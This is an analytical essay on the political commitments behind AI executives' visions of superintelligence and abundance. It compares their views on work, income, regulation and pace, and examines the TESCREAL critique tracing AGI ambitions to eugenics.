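# Political commitments in visions of AI utopia and superintelligence

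## What the visions are and how a vision can be political

Several AI companies say they are working towards machines that surpass people at almost everything. Their leaders have published essays on the world they expect to follow, in which diseases are cured, work is transformed and there is enough wealth for everyone. Philosophers and science-fiction writers described such worlds long before these companies existed. Critics object that in these essays the company leaders also take sides, often without saying so, on who should own things, who should have to work, who decides and whose way of life counts. Some critics go further and say the whole pursuit has ties to eugenics, to the interests of owners or to the far right. Defenders answer that people of almost any politics could want the same machines. Much of this dispute depends on what makes a vision of the future political.

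### One passage, two readings

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on what he calls personal superintelligence, an AI agent for every person that works around the clock on that person's behalf. He promises that Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and sell more computing power to those who want it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says this auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and steer capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

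If the passage is read as a forecast, we can eventually check whether Meta keeps a free version running and whether billions of people use it. We can also check the claim about price, though the lowest possible price may still be high, because an auction holds prices down when there is spare capacity and pushes them up when there isn't.

Read as a political proposal, the passage is Zuckerberg's answer to who should get machine intelligence when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose a hedge fund bids $1,000 for the last hour of computing time to improve a trade, while the parent of a sick child bids $50, all the family can spare, to search for a treatment. The fund wins, but bids depend on wealth as well as need. Whether the hour has gone to what people collectively find most valuable therefore depends on whether one accepts bids as the measure of value. Equal shares, a queue, priority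 for medicine or a vote would each divide computing time differently, and none of these methods is neutral either.

Zuckerberg is open about most of this. He calls what he is offering a philosophy, names free enterprise among the right values for the future, and argues that people should decide for themselves what the best life is, since the question has no single objective answer. Because people have different amounts to spend, letting bids decide is not the same as letting people decide. The free version narrows that gap but does not close it.

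Other writers leave more of their politics unstated. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted in June 2025, Altman, the head of OpenAI, mentions "whole classes of jobs going away" and adds that the world will be getting rich so quickly that people can consider policies they never could before. He writes this as a forecast, but it assumes that the job losses come first, that a new social contract comes later and is funded by the proceeds, and that the people in those jobs have no say over whether to make the trade. Yet Altman also openly asks for superintelligence to be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and wants society to set the broad limits on its use. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls it "politics masked as predictions" when executives warn of a dangerous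 technology while racing to build it. The phrase is a fair description of Altman's sentence about jobs, but it is mostly wrong for Zuckerberg's essay, which is openly political.

### The terms

A *vision* is a public description of a future with very capable machines that its author intends to guide action now. This definition excludes most novels and purely technical forecasts. A *political commitment* is a stance on who should hold power, own things, work, decide or count, whether the author states it or presupposes it. Having such commitments is not a fault, since every budget and school curriculum rests on some.

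*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, here means a machine able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* means one that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Neither usage is universal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows, by sorting existing definitions, that researchers and companies do not agree on what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak prefers a test in which it must walk into an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass the first test and fail the second, so two people with the same facts can disagree on whether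 AGI has arrived. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, imagines a system more skilled than the most capable humans that carries out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, which puts it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence as defined here.

These differences matter to the political argument. Someone who adopts OpenAI's wording measures progress by paid work, which excludes raising one's own children. Someone who leaves out physical tasks, as a well-known framework for grading AI systems does, ranks mental work above manual work, or at least considers it first.

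### Three ways to criticise an ideology

Critics usually call a belief system with political commitments an *ideology*. Social scientists often use the word neutrally, for any shared set of beliefs and values that guides political action, such as liberalism or socialism. Philosophers more often use it as an accusation. Raymond Geuss distinguished three versions of the accusation in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Buchanan and Levinson (2025) label them epistemic, functional and genetic in *Theories of Ideology*.

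An epistemic critic says that people formed the belief in a faulty way, so that it is false or hides choices they could have made differently. This critic would complain that the auction leaves readers thinking markets are simply how abundance is shared out. A functional critic says that the belief supports an unjust order, because people who accept the auction will also accept Meta's position as the auctioneer. A genetic critic says that we should drop the belief once we know where it came from, perhaps because its author made a fortune in just such a market.

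These accusations need different proofs, and switching between them mid-argument causes much confusion. A functional criticism can be correct even if the belief is true. The belief that superintelligence is close, for example, may be true and still help a company fend off regulators. The genetic criticism is the weakest on its own. Chemistry grew out of alchemy, but that is no reason to reject the periodic table. A bad origin is a reason to examine a belief more closely, but to discredit the belief, a critic has to show that the original problem still affects it.

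All three can also apply to the person who makes them. If ideology is everywhere, the critic has no obvious way of knowing that her own view is free of it. One answer is that she only has to apply ordinary standards of evidence more strictly than other people do. Buchanan and Levinson find this unsatisfying, since ideology may have distorted those standards too, or the facts they are applied to. They think it more promising to study people who did see past the prejudices of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. An easier answer is that all thinking is ideological, including the critic's. McGrath, in *The Insidious Ambiguity of Ideology*, calls that position untenable and damaging to political debate, and would reserve the word for a particular vice in thinking that anyone may fall into at times. Her advice is sound for the dispute over AI, because if every vision is ideological,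 calling Zuckerberg's ideological is no criticism of it.

### Five kinds of tie

Critics who say that the pursuit of superintelligence is bound up with some politics can mean at least five different things.

People who call a vision political may mean that the concept of intelligence is itself political. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one used to both describe and praise, as "healthy" is. Anyone who defines machine intelligence has therefore judged which abilities are worth having. Evidence that every workable definition ranks some abilities above others, and that the ranking affects funding and research, would support this claim. Evidence that laboratories could change definitions and still build the same system would count against it. The ranking is easy to show, but its effect on funding and research is much harder to show.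 Even if both were shown, the connection to politics may be weak, because a preference for abstract reasoning over making coffee implies nothing about who should own the machine.

A claim of descent is about where a vision's ideas came from. The best-known example comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements behind the pursuit of AGI and trace that family back to eugenics. O'Sullivan traces a different line, from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation through internet rationalists to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and concludes that talk of superintelligence is "a cultural product". That is true, but epidemiology is a cultural product too, so the description doesn't set talk of superintelligence apart from established science. Good evidence of descent would be documents linking the earlier thinkers to the later ones, plus signs that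 the inherited idea still shapes what the later ones propose. The claim is weaker if the later thinkers have rejected that idea, or if people with opposite politics share the same intellectual ancestors.

Other critics point to who leads the companies, who funds them, and whom these people give money to at elections. The natural evidence for this claim is donation records, surveys, and company decisions that would make little sense without the leaders' politics. A workforce spread across the political spectrum would count against it, as would a company that kept the same direction after its leaders changed their political allegiance.

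Critics also ask whose interests a vision serves. Within a day of the appearance of Zuckerberg's essay, Jay Barmann wrote for a San Francisco news site, in *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto* (2026), that it seemed to be basically a case for Meta's AI platforms over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The vision does fit Meta's business closely, since a personal agent would tie together the social networks, messaging services and smart glasses that Meta already sells or runs. But a vision can suit a company without existing *because* it suits the company, and critics who speak of what a vision "functions" to do are claiming that it exists for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), they must identify a feedback or selection mechanism, deliberate or not, by which useful beliefs spread and useless ones die out.

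O'Sullivan has the beginnings of one: money goes to those who promise AGI, young researchers follow the money, and other approaches to AI are left short of both. Evidence that founders with a story investors like raise more than equally able founders without one, or that companies rewrite their visions when their business changes, would strengthen his case. Evidence that leaders stick to a story against their own interests would weaken it. Real cases can be ambiguous. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. That looks like a sacrifice for a company that sells capability, but limits agreed among the leading laboratories may also suit them.

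The last kind of tie comes from the technology's material requirements. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the Zuckerberg essay, identifies this as the essay's central contradiction: superintelligence for each individual requires enormous infrastructure, which favours the largest operators, so a plan to distribute power could end in a more centralised platform than before. This resembles the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that some technologies require or favour particular arrangements of power. Huxiu's argument gains support if only a handful of organisations can supply the chips, energy and money needed, regardless of law or ownership. It would be weakened by comparable systems built cheaply, or by large systems under the effective control of many people.

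### Structural and contingent ties

Suppose the landlord of a village pub hangs a party's banner over the bar and gives the party money. This political tie is *contingent*, because it depends on who is in charge. If the landlord sells the pub, the banner will come down, and the new landlord may vote the other way. But the new landlord will want low beer taxes just as much, so the pub's interest in them is a *structural* political tie, one that would remain if the people in charge were replaced.

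Whether an interest is structural can depend on who the replacements are. If the villagers buy the pub and run it as a cooperative, they will still dislike beer taxes, but they may stop caring about profit. An interest in profit is therefore structural when one private owner replaces another, but may not be when the form of ownership changes. So anyone who calls a tie between superintelligence and some politics structural should say whether they imagine replacing the chief executive, the shareholders, or private ownership itself.

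Ties between a vision and a politics that run through people are contingent almost by definition. A tie through material needs, if it exists, is among the most structural, though better engineering could still loosen it. Ties through descent or interests could be either contingent or structural. Contingent ties can do plenty of harm while they last, but they call for a different remedy, such as replacing the people involved without abandoning the vision.

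### Where the debate came from

Most of these ideas predate AI companies. In September 1995, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two researchers at the University of Westminster, published *The Californian Ideology*, an essay on the politics of the early internet, in the London magazine *Mute*. The essay argued that the West Coast technology industry had combined ideas from two old opponents, the New Left and the New Right. The industry took the hope of an "electronic agora", a public square without censors, from the New Left of the 1960s, and the "electronic marketplace", in which every skilled worker could become a successful entrepreneur, from the New Right. In the essay's account, the belief that technology would bring freedom by itself let people hold both hopes without choosing between them. Zuckerberg's forecast of a more entrepreneurial economy, in which people start businesses without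 raising money or hiring large teams, fits this description.

Barbrook and Cameron used all three of Geuss's criticisms. They argued that the free-market story was false, because Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine with £17,470 of British government money and the internet relied almost entirely on American federal funds for its first twenty years. The story also suited well-paid technical workers who did not want higher taxes. And it grew out of the political defeat of the counterculture, whose heirs settled for personal freedom inside the market. The essay briefly discusses AI, which they saw as a wish for slave labour without slaves, and the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped to leave the human body behind and live as machines.

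*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) collects several of the rude replies to Barbrook and Cameron's essay. Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired*, accused the pair of a "profound ignorance" of how technology spreads. He argued that rich early adopters pay high prices, and that their money makes the product cheap for everyone else. This is a serious economic argument, and a version of it could be used today to defend selling extra computing power to those who can pay. Jeffrey Kaplan, a self-described veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that faith in technology had hardly defined the counterculture.

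Kaplan's complaint was about history, and the historian Fred Turner later supplied much of what the essay lacked. His book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows the network of people around Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for self-education and independent living first published in 1968. According to Hepp and colleagues' summary, Turner found that this network had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists imagined the personal computer, to the early online community The WELL, and to *Wired*. Using named people and documents, he showed that part of the counterculture fed into Silicon Valley's commercial libertarianism. This claim is narrower than Barbrook and Cameron's thesis and much better supported.

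Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, added a more neutral concept, the *sociotechnical imaginary*. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition of these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". People who hold such a vision share an idea of the social order that science and technology can bring about and that will in turn support more science and technology. By this definition, one executive's essay isn't an imaginary, however many people read it, but it becomes part of one when institutions start to act on its vision. There were signs of this in Washington by October 2026, where, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence".

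The concept is neutral, so it also applies to the critics. Oldenburg and Papyshev used the same questions to analyze three texts: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning of human extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They found that Andreessen's manifesto presents a libertarian picture of the good society, while the text from Gebru's institute presents a left-wing one in which communities share power and may refuse a technology outright.

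## What the builders of superintelligence promise

The leaders of the big AI companies describe much the same future, in which doctors can cure almost anything, goods cost next to nothing, and machines do most of what people now do for pay. They agree much less about who would still have a job, who would support everyone else, and how fast to get there.

### The promised world

Amodei gave the most detailed account in 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and guesses at what they could achieve in five to ten years. He suggests that most mental illness could become curable and that about half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would lift sub-Saharan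 Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level within five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, so getting close to China's level would take the full ten years.

Altman writes more about daily life. In *The Intelligence Age*, a post of September 2024, he looked forward to a "personal AI team" for each person and a virtual tutor for every child (quoted in *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024). He thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (reported in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days after the post would be early 2030. By June 2025, Altman expected that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

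Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that he expected "radical abundance" once AI had solved what he calls root-node problems, such as disease and energy, on which many others depend. According to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026), Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at the White House in September 2026 that AI and robots would most likely bring a universal high income and give everyone better healthcare than he gets himself.

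Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wants every physical good to become as cheap as a pencil and the human population to grow to 50 billion or more. He insists that he is not a utopian, because he takes people as they are. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on their investment firm's podcast, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The firm reposted the episode in January 2026, so Andreessen presumably still stands by the manifesto.

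### The argument for speed

Most of these writers share most of a moral argument for getting there quickly. It runs roughly like this:

1. Disease, poverty and scarcity do enormous harm, and people could end most of it if they knew how.
2. The main thing they lack is intelligence, meaning enough capable minds working on the problem.
3. Machines can soon supply that intelligence in huge amounts.
4. The benefits will reach the people who are suffering.
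5. So every year of delay costs the lives that the machines would have saved in that year.

Andreessen states the conclusion most bluntly, calling a death "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but people kept that AI from existing.

Much depends on the claim that intelligence is the bottleneck, and Amodei defends it best. He starts from the economic idea that adding more of one ingredient helps only while that ingredient is the scarce one. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He says extra intelligence is likewise no use where progress is limited by the speed at which cells grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, or physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

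Amodei thinks biology is different. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, the field could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

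This argument works better for discoveries than for cures. Amodei picks his examples from ideas that worked, and a list of successes tends to make a shortage of ideas look like the main obstacle. A new drug also has to go through trials. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and warns that AI could jam it. He wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI predictions of properties such as toxicity in place of some animal tests, once the predictions are good enough.

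Researchers will learn from evidence whether intelligence is the bottleneck and whether machines can supply it, but politics will partly determine whether the benefits reach the people who need them. Amodei acknowledges that his dream scenario is "not what happens by default", and says it would be a terrible moral failure if rich countries pulled further ahead. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that increasing equality "does not seem technologically determined".

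Andreessen is more confident, because the economist William Nordhaus found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. Andreessen reads this as proof that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But an average over past technologies may not hold for one that replaces workers in general, and it does not measure how the other 98% was distributed.

Concluding from this that "delay costs lives" requires another premise, about risk. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 20 million of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A year's delay then means 20 million more deaths. But if the builders spend that year on safety work, and this lowers the probability that the machines kill all 8 billion people by a quarter of one percentage point, the delay saves as many lives in expectation as it loses, since 20 million is 0.25% of 8 billion.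 Anyone who thinks a year of safety work would lower the probability by more than that should favour the delay, using the same count of lives as Andreessen. He doesn't make this calculation because he lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

How much safer a year's delay would make superintelligence is an empirical question, though a very hard one to answer, but who may take the risk of building it is a political question. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for herself, whereas a company building superintelligence would be taking a risk on behalf of 8 billion people, and no company has asked them whether they accept it.

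Altman also presents abundance as a way to avoid political choices. In *Abundant Intelligence*, posted in September 2025, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth. He wrote that if there isn't enough for both, someone will have to choose, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Building more would remove the choice between cancer and tutoring, but even with twenty gigawatts, someone would have to decide whether to use computing power for heart disease and where to put the power stations.

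### Who works and who gets paid

Altman expects people to keep working. He writes that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He is more worried about income. In *Three Observations*, he writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. Apart from the dividend he once proposed, his most concrete idea is a "compute budget" that would let everyone on earth use a lot of AI. He thinks relentlessly driving down the price of AI might work just as well. Neither idea would directly provide an income, though people without wages might be able to sell their computing time or use it to earn money.

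Andreessen says people will find work however good machines become, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, still employs the secretary, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't bill. He opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", but says markets can pay for a welfare system to protect the vulnerable.

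In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could make the trade not worthwhile, and any wages that remain may be very low. He is right about the theory, because comparative advantage implies that both parties can gain from trading, but not that the weaker one can live on the proceeds. If a machine drafts a contract for ten cents, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same contract. It is uncertain how soon machines will get that cheap, and in which occupations.

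In the same essay, from January 2026, Amodei repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and says that in the end it "will be able to do everything". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he first asks governments for small measures: better data on job losses, partial compensation for people who move to lower-paid jobs, and tax breaks for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour falls permanently, he suggests long-term income support for a large share of the workforce, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Altman's dividend would also have come from taxes, on large companies and on land.

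Musk makes larger promises with less explanation. In November 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within about twenty years. At the White House he said that AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*). Both predictions can be true only if people keep choosing to work. That same month he said that money might "not even matter" in the future (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). By December he was promising a "universal epic income" in five to ten years. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) notes that he hasn't explained how anyone would pay for it, and that the Tesla robots it relies on entered production only in October.

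Zuckerberg dislikes the idea of such payments. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter from Meta, he accuses unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He would rather give each person an AI that helps them pursue their own aims. He doesn't say what would happen to people who want to keep jobs that AI has taken over.

### Life after work

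The builders have less to say about what people would do all day. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships and difficult projects. He doesn't mind that someone else bikes up a mountain faster, and he points out that people still devote their lives to chess although computers play it better. Andreessen fears a comfortable world, and he ends his list of enemies with Nietzsche's Last Man, who is content, takes no risks and wants nothing great.

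In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that humanity has built superintelligence safely and governs itself well, and asks what would be left for people to do. He distinguishes two ways in which people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for pay, so people turn to gardening, sport or their children. In deep redundancy, technology makes many of those activities pointless too. People wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a device could put knowledge into their heads, and a robot might even be a better parent. Amodei's cyclist would still have a reason to ride if he did it for the joy, but not if he did it only for his health. In the most extreme case Bostrom considers, people can also alter their own mental states at will, so the cyclist could feel that joy without riding.

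Bostrom gives several answers. People could still feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as appreciating beauty or understanding something deep. They could pursue activities for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole with a club, although carrying it there would be easier. And some purposes would survive because of other people. If a friend wants you in particular to come to her wedding, a robot can't take your place. People would lose the feeling that someone would go hungry or die without their efforts. Bostrom thinks a life could be very good without that feeling, but Andreessen, who writes that "man was meant to be useful", would probably disagree.

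Bostrom's book is mostly about values, but some of it is political. If wages vanish, people have to live on what they own or on what others redistribute to them. Bostrom also warns that abundance won't last if the population grows faster than the economy, so Andreessen's hope for 50 billion people or more is also a policy question.

The table sets out how each of them answers four questions.

| | Who works? | Who receives the income? | Who decides? | What is a good life? |
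|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Most people, in new jobs | Unsettled; cheap AI or a compute budget for all | Users, within limits that society sets | Family, play, making things for each other |
| Amodei | Few people, in the end | Everyone, through taxes | Democracies, with checks on states and companies | Relationships and chosen projects |
| Andreessen | Everyone, for ever | Workers through wages, buyers through lower prices | Buyers and sellers | Striving and being useful |
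| Zuckerberg | People directing their own AI | Silent in the 2025 letter | Individuals | Pursuing one's own aims |
| Musk | Those who want to | Everyone; silent on who pays | Unclear | Plenty and good health |
| Hassabis | People with AI tools, at first | Everyone, fairly; silent on how | Governments and international bodies | Discovery and exploration |
| Bostrom | Nobody needs to | Owners, or everyone by redistribution | Assumes good government | Pleasure, rich experience, chosen purposes |

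### Rules, open models and pace

The builders disagree most sharply about who decides. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic supported state laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. Amodei says such laws are no longer enough, and wants governments to regulate the most powerful models as they regulate aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block any model that failed these tests.

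Andreessen would see this as the work of the enemy, since he counts "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the slogans of the campaign against technology. His better objection is to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep others out. A large laboratory can afford audits that would put a small one out of business. Amodei's partial answer is that the disclosure laws he backed in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. His newer proposal would apply to any model above a threshold of computing power.

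They also differ on open release, which means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it runs on, so that anyone can use or alter it. Altman wrote in February 2025 that giving people more control over AI would probably include "open-sourcing more". The alternative he saw was authoritarian governments using AI to watch and control their populations. Zuckerberg has moved away from open release. Meta had been the best-known American champion of open models, but in the July 2025 letter he said that the company must be careful about what it releases. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back. Amodei's proposals leave little room for open release of the most powerful models. He wants companies to guard their weights against theft and governments to be able to reverse a release, which is impossible once thousands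 of people have copied the weights.

Amodei gives states the largest role. He compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join. He doesn't fully trust the democracies either, and would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk. Andreessen also wants America and its allies to be strong, but expects that strength to come from technology and markets. Hassabis has suggested international bodies, including a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

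In 2024, Altman worried about a shortage of computing power. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if AI stayed scarce, people might fight wars over it and it might become a tool for the rich. That is an argument for building fast, but in November 2026 he and Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer while researchers worked on problems such as cancer. Andreessen wants to accelerate AI development without qualification.

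Amodei takes a middle position. He calls stopping "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. But he argues that the democracies could gain a lead of a few years by keeping advanced chips from those countries, and use part of that lead to build more carefully. This works only if they don't use the whole lead to get further ahead, and Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to impose any restraint on it.

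## The claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI, with its promises of cures and abundance, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her research on biased algorithms. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist movement until about 2019 and now considers it dangerous. In April 2024 they published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their argument by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that because of these roots, racism, sexism and other old prejudices remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI, and the systems they build harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

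The claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics is a serious accusation. Eugenicists tried to improve a population by controlling who had children or which traits those children inherited, and California sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979.

Gebru and Torres's argument also combines five claims: that seven movements belong together, that they descend from eugenics, that many of their members still share the eugenicists' prejudices, that the movements drive the pursuit of AGI, and that this pursuit does harm. Someone could easily accept the claim about harm and reject the rest.

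### Seven movements, one acronym

At a public event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym TESCREAL was a way to save space. The same people kept turning up in several movements at once, and listing all their affiliations made the paper unmanageable.

| Movement | Beginnings | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
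| Transhumanism | Word popularised in 1957, organised movement from the late 1980s | People should use technology to go beyond present human limits |
| Extropianism | Extropy Institute, 1988 | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | Word from 1991, Ray Kurzweil's bestseller in 2005 | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people |
| Cosmism (modern) | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 | Our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through the universe and remake it |
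| Rationalism | The website LessWrong, 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Word from 2017 | Effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations |

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermists combine themes from the other movements into one view of what the future should be.

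The overlap in people is easy to document. Nick Bostrom was active among the Extropians in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, helped to found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, was also an active Extropian and later founded LessWrong and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", was a transhumanist and a cosmist, took part in the Extropian movement, and co-wrote the first book on AGI. Gebru says that reading Goertzel persuaded her that the link to eugenics was direct, because he wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond humanity.

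At least one supposed member, Marc Andreessen, didn't mind the label. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) points out that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. He may have been joking, but he evidently thought the acronym referred to something.

The overlap is much smaller away from these central figures. Most of it involves a few prolific founders, and it doesn't show what an ordinary effective altruist, who may give a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, thinks about digital minds. Gebru and Torres accept part of this. According to Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they say the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though many people working on it don't hold these views or notice how close they are to the ideologies.

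They also point to money. Jaiswal reports their estimate that current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That much money surely helped the movements grow, but it is weak evidence of what the funders wanted. Gebru says Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, but people who invest in an AI company may just want a profit. Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to humanity's survival, is better evidence of belief. Some of the money has gone to opponents of AGI. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, lists the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin as a top donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky wants AGI research stopped.

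### From Huxley to Bostrom

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and its followers hoped to change a population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second came with genetic engineering and related technologies, which might change people within a single generation. Philosophers often call this second kind *liberal eugenics*, because parents rather than the state would choose. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of the second wave.

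Their main link between the waves is the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley wrote that once enough people could say "I believe in transhumanism", humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human ancestor. Torres dates the words to 1950, but they appear in Huxley (1957), *New bottles for new wine*. Globaia's digest says Huxley developed the idea while he was president of the society, but he published this essay two years before he took office. These slips matter little, because nobody doubts that Huxley was a eugenicist.

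Huxley's definition of transhumanism in the same essay is more important. The passage, reproduced in *Julian Huxley on Human Potential*, defines it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is quite different from Goertzel's hope for digital successors. Torres also acknowledges that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism, wanted eugenicists to give up racism. *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II* (Riskin, 2026) describes Huxley as personifying the link between eugenics, genetics and the modern synthesis, which joined Darwin's theory of natural selection to the study of genes. Any objection to transhumanism based on its descent from Huxley would therefore apply to modern evolutionary biology too.

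The next step in the argument is a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed threats to humanity's future. One was "dysgenic" pressure, an old eugenicist term for the worry that less gifted people are having more children. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres quotes Bostrom's warning that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places, so that we might in time become a "less brainy but more fertile species".

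Torres's quotation from *Existential Risks* stops too early. In the next paragraph, Bostrom points out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century. He then says that human evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue moot. He also rates the whole category this threat belongs to as much less likely than sudden catastrophe. Readers who see only the extract would think Bostrom was far more worried than he was.

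But another part of the passage supports Torres's claim. One development Bostrom had in mind was genetic engineering that would let parents give their children genes correlated with "intellectual capacity, physical health, longevity, and other desirable traits". He mentions this without any sign of disapproval, and in 2014 he published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Torres reports its estimate that repeating the selection ten times could raise IQ by up to 130 points. So Bostrom shared the old eugenicists' interest in breeding for intelligence, though with parents in charge and without the panic about who was having children.

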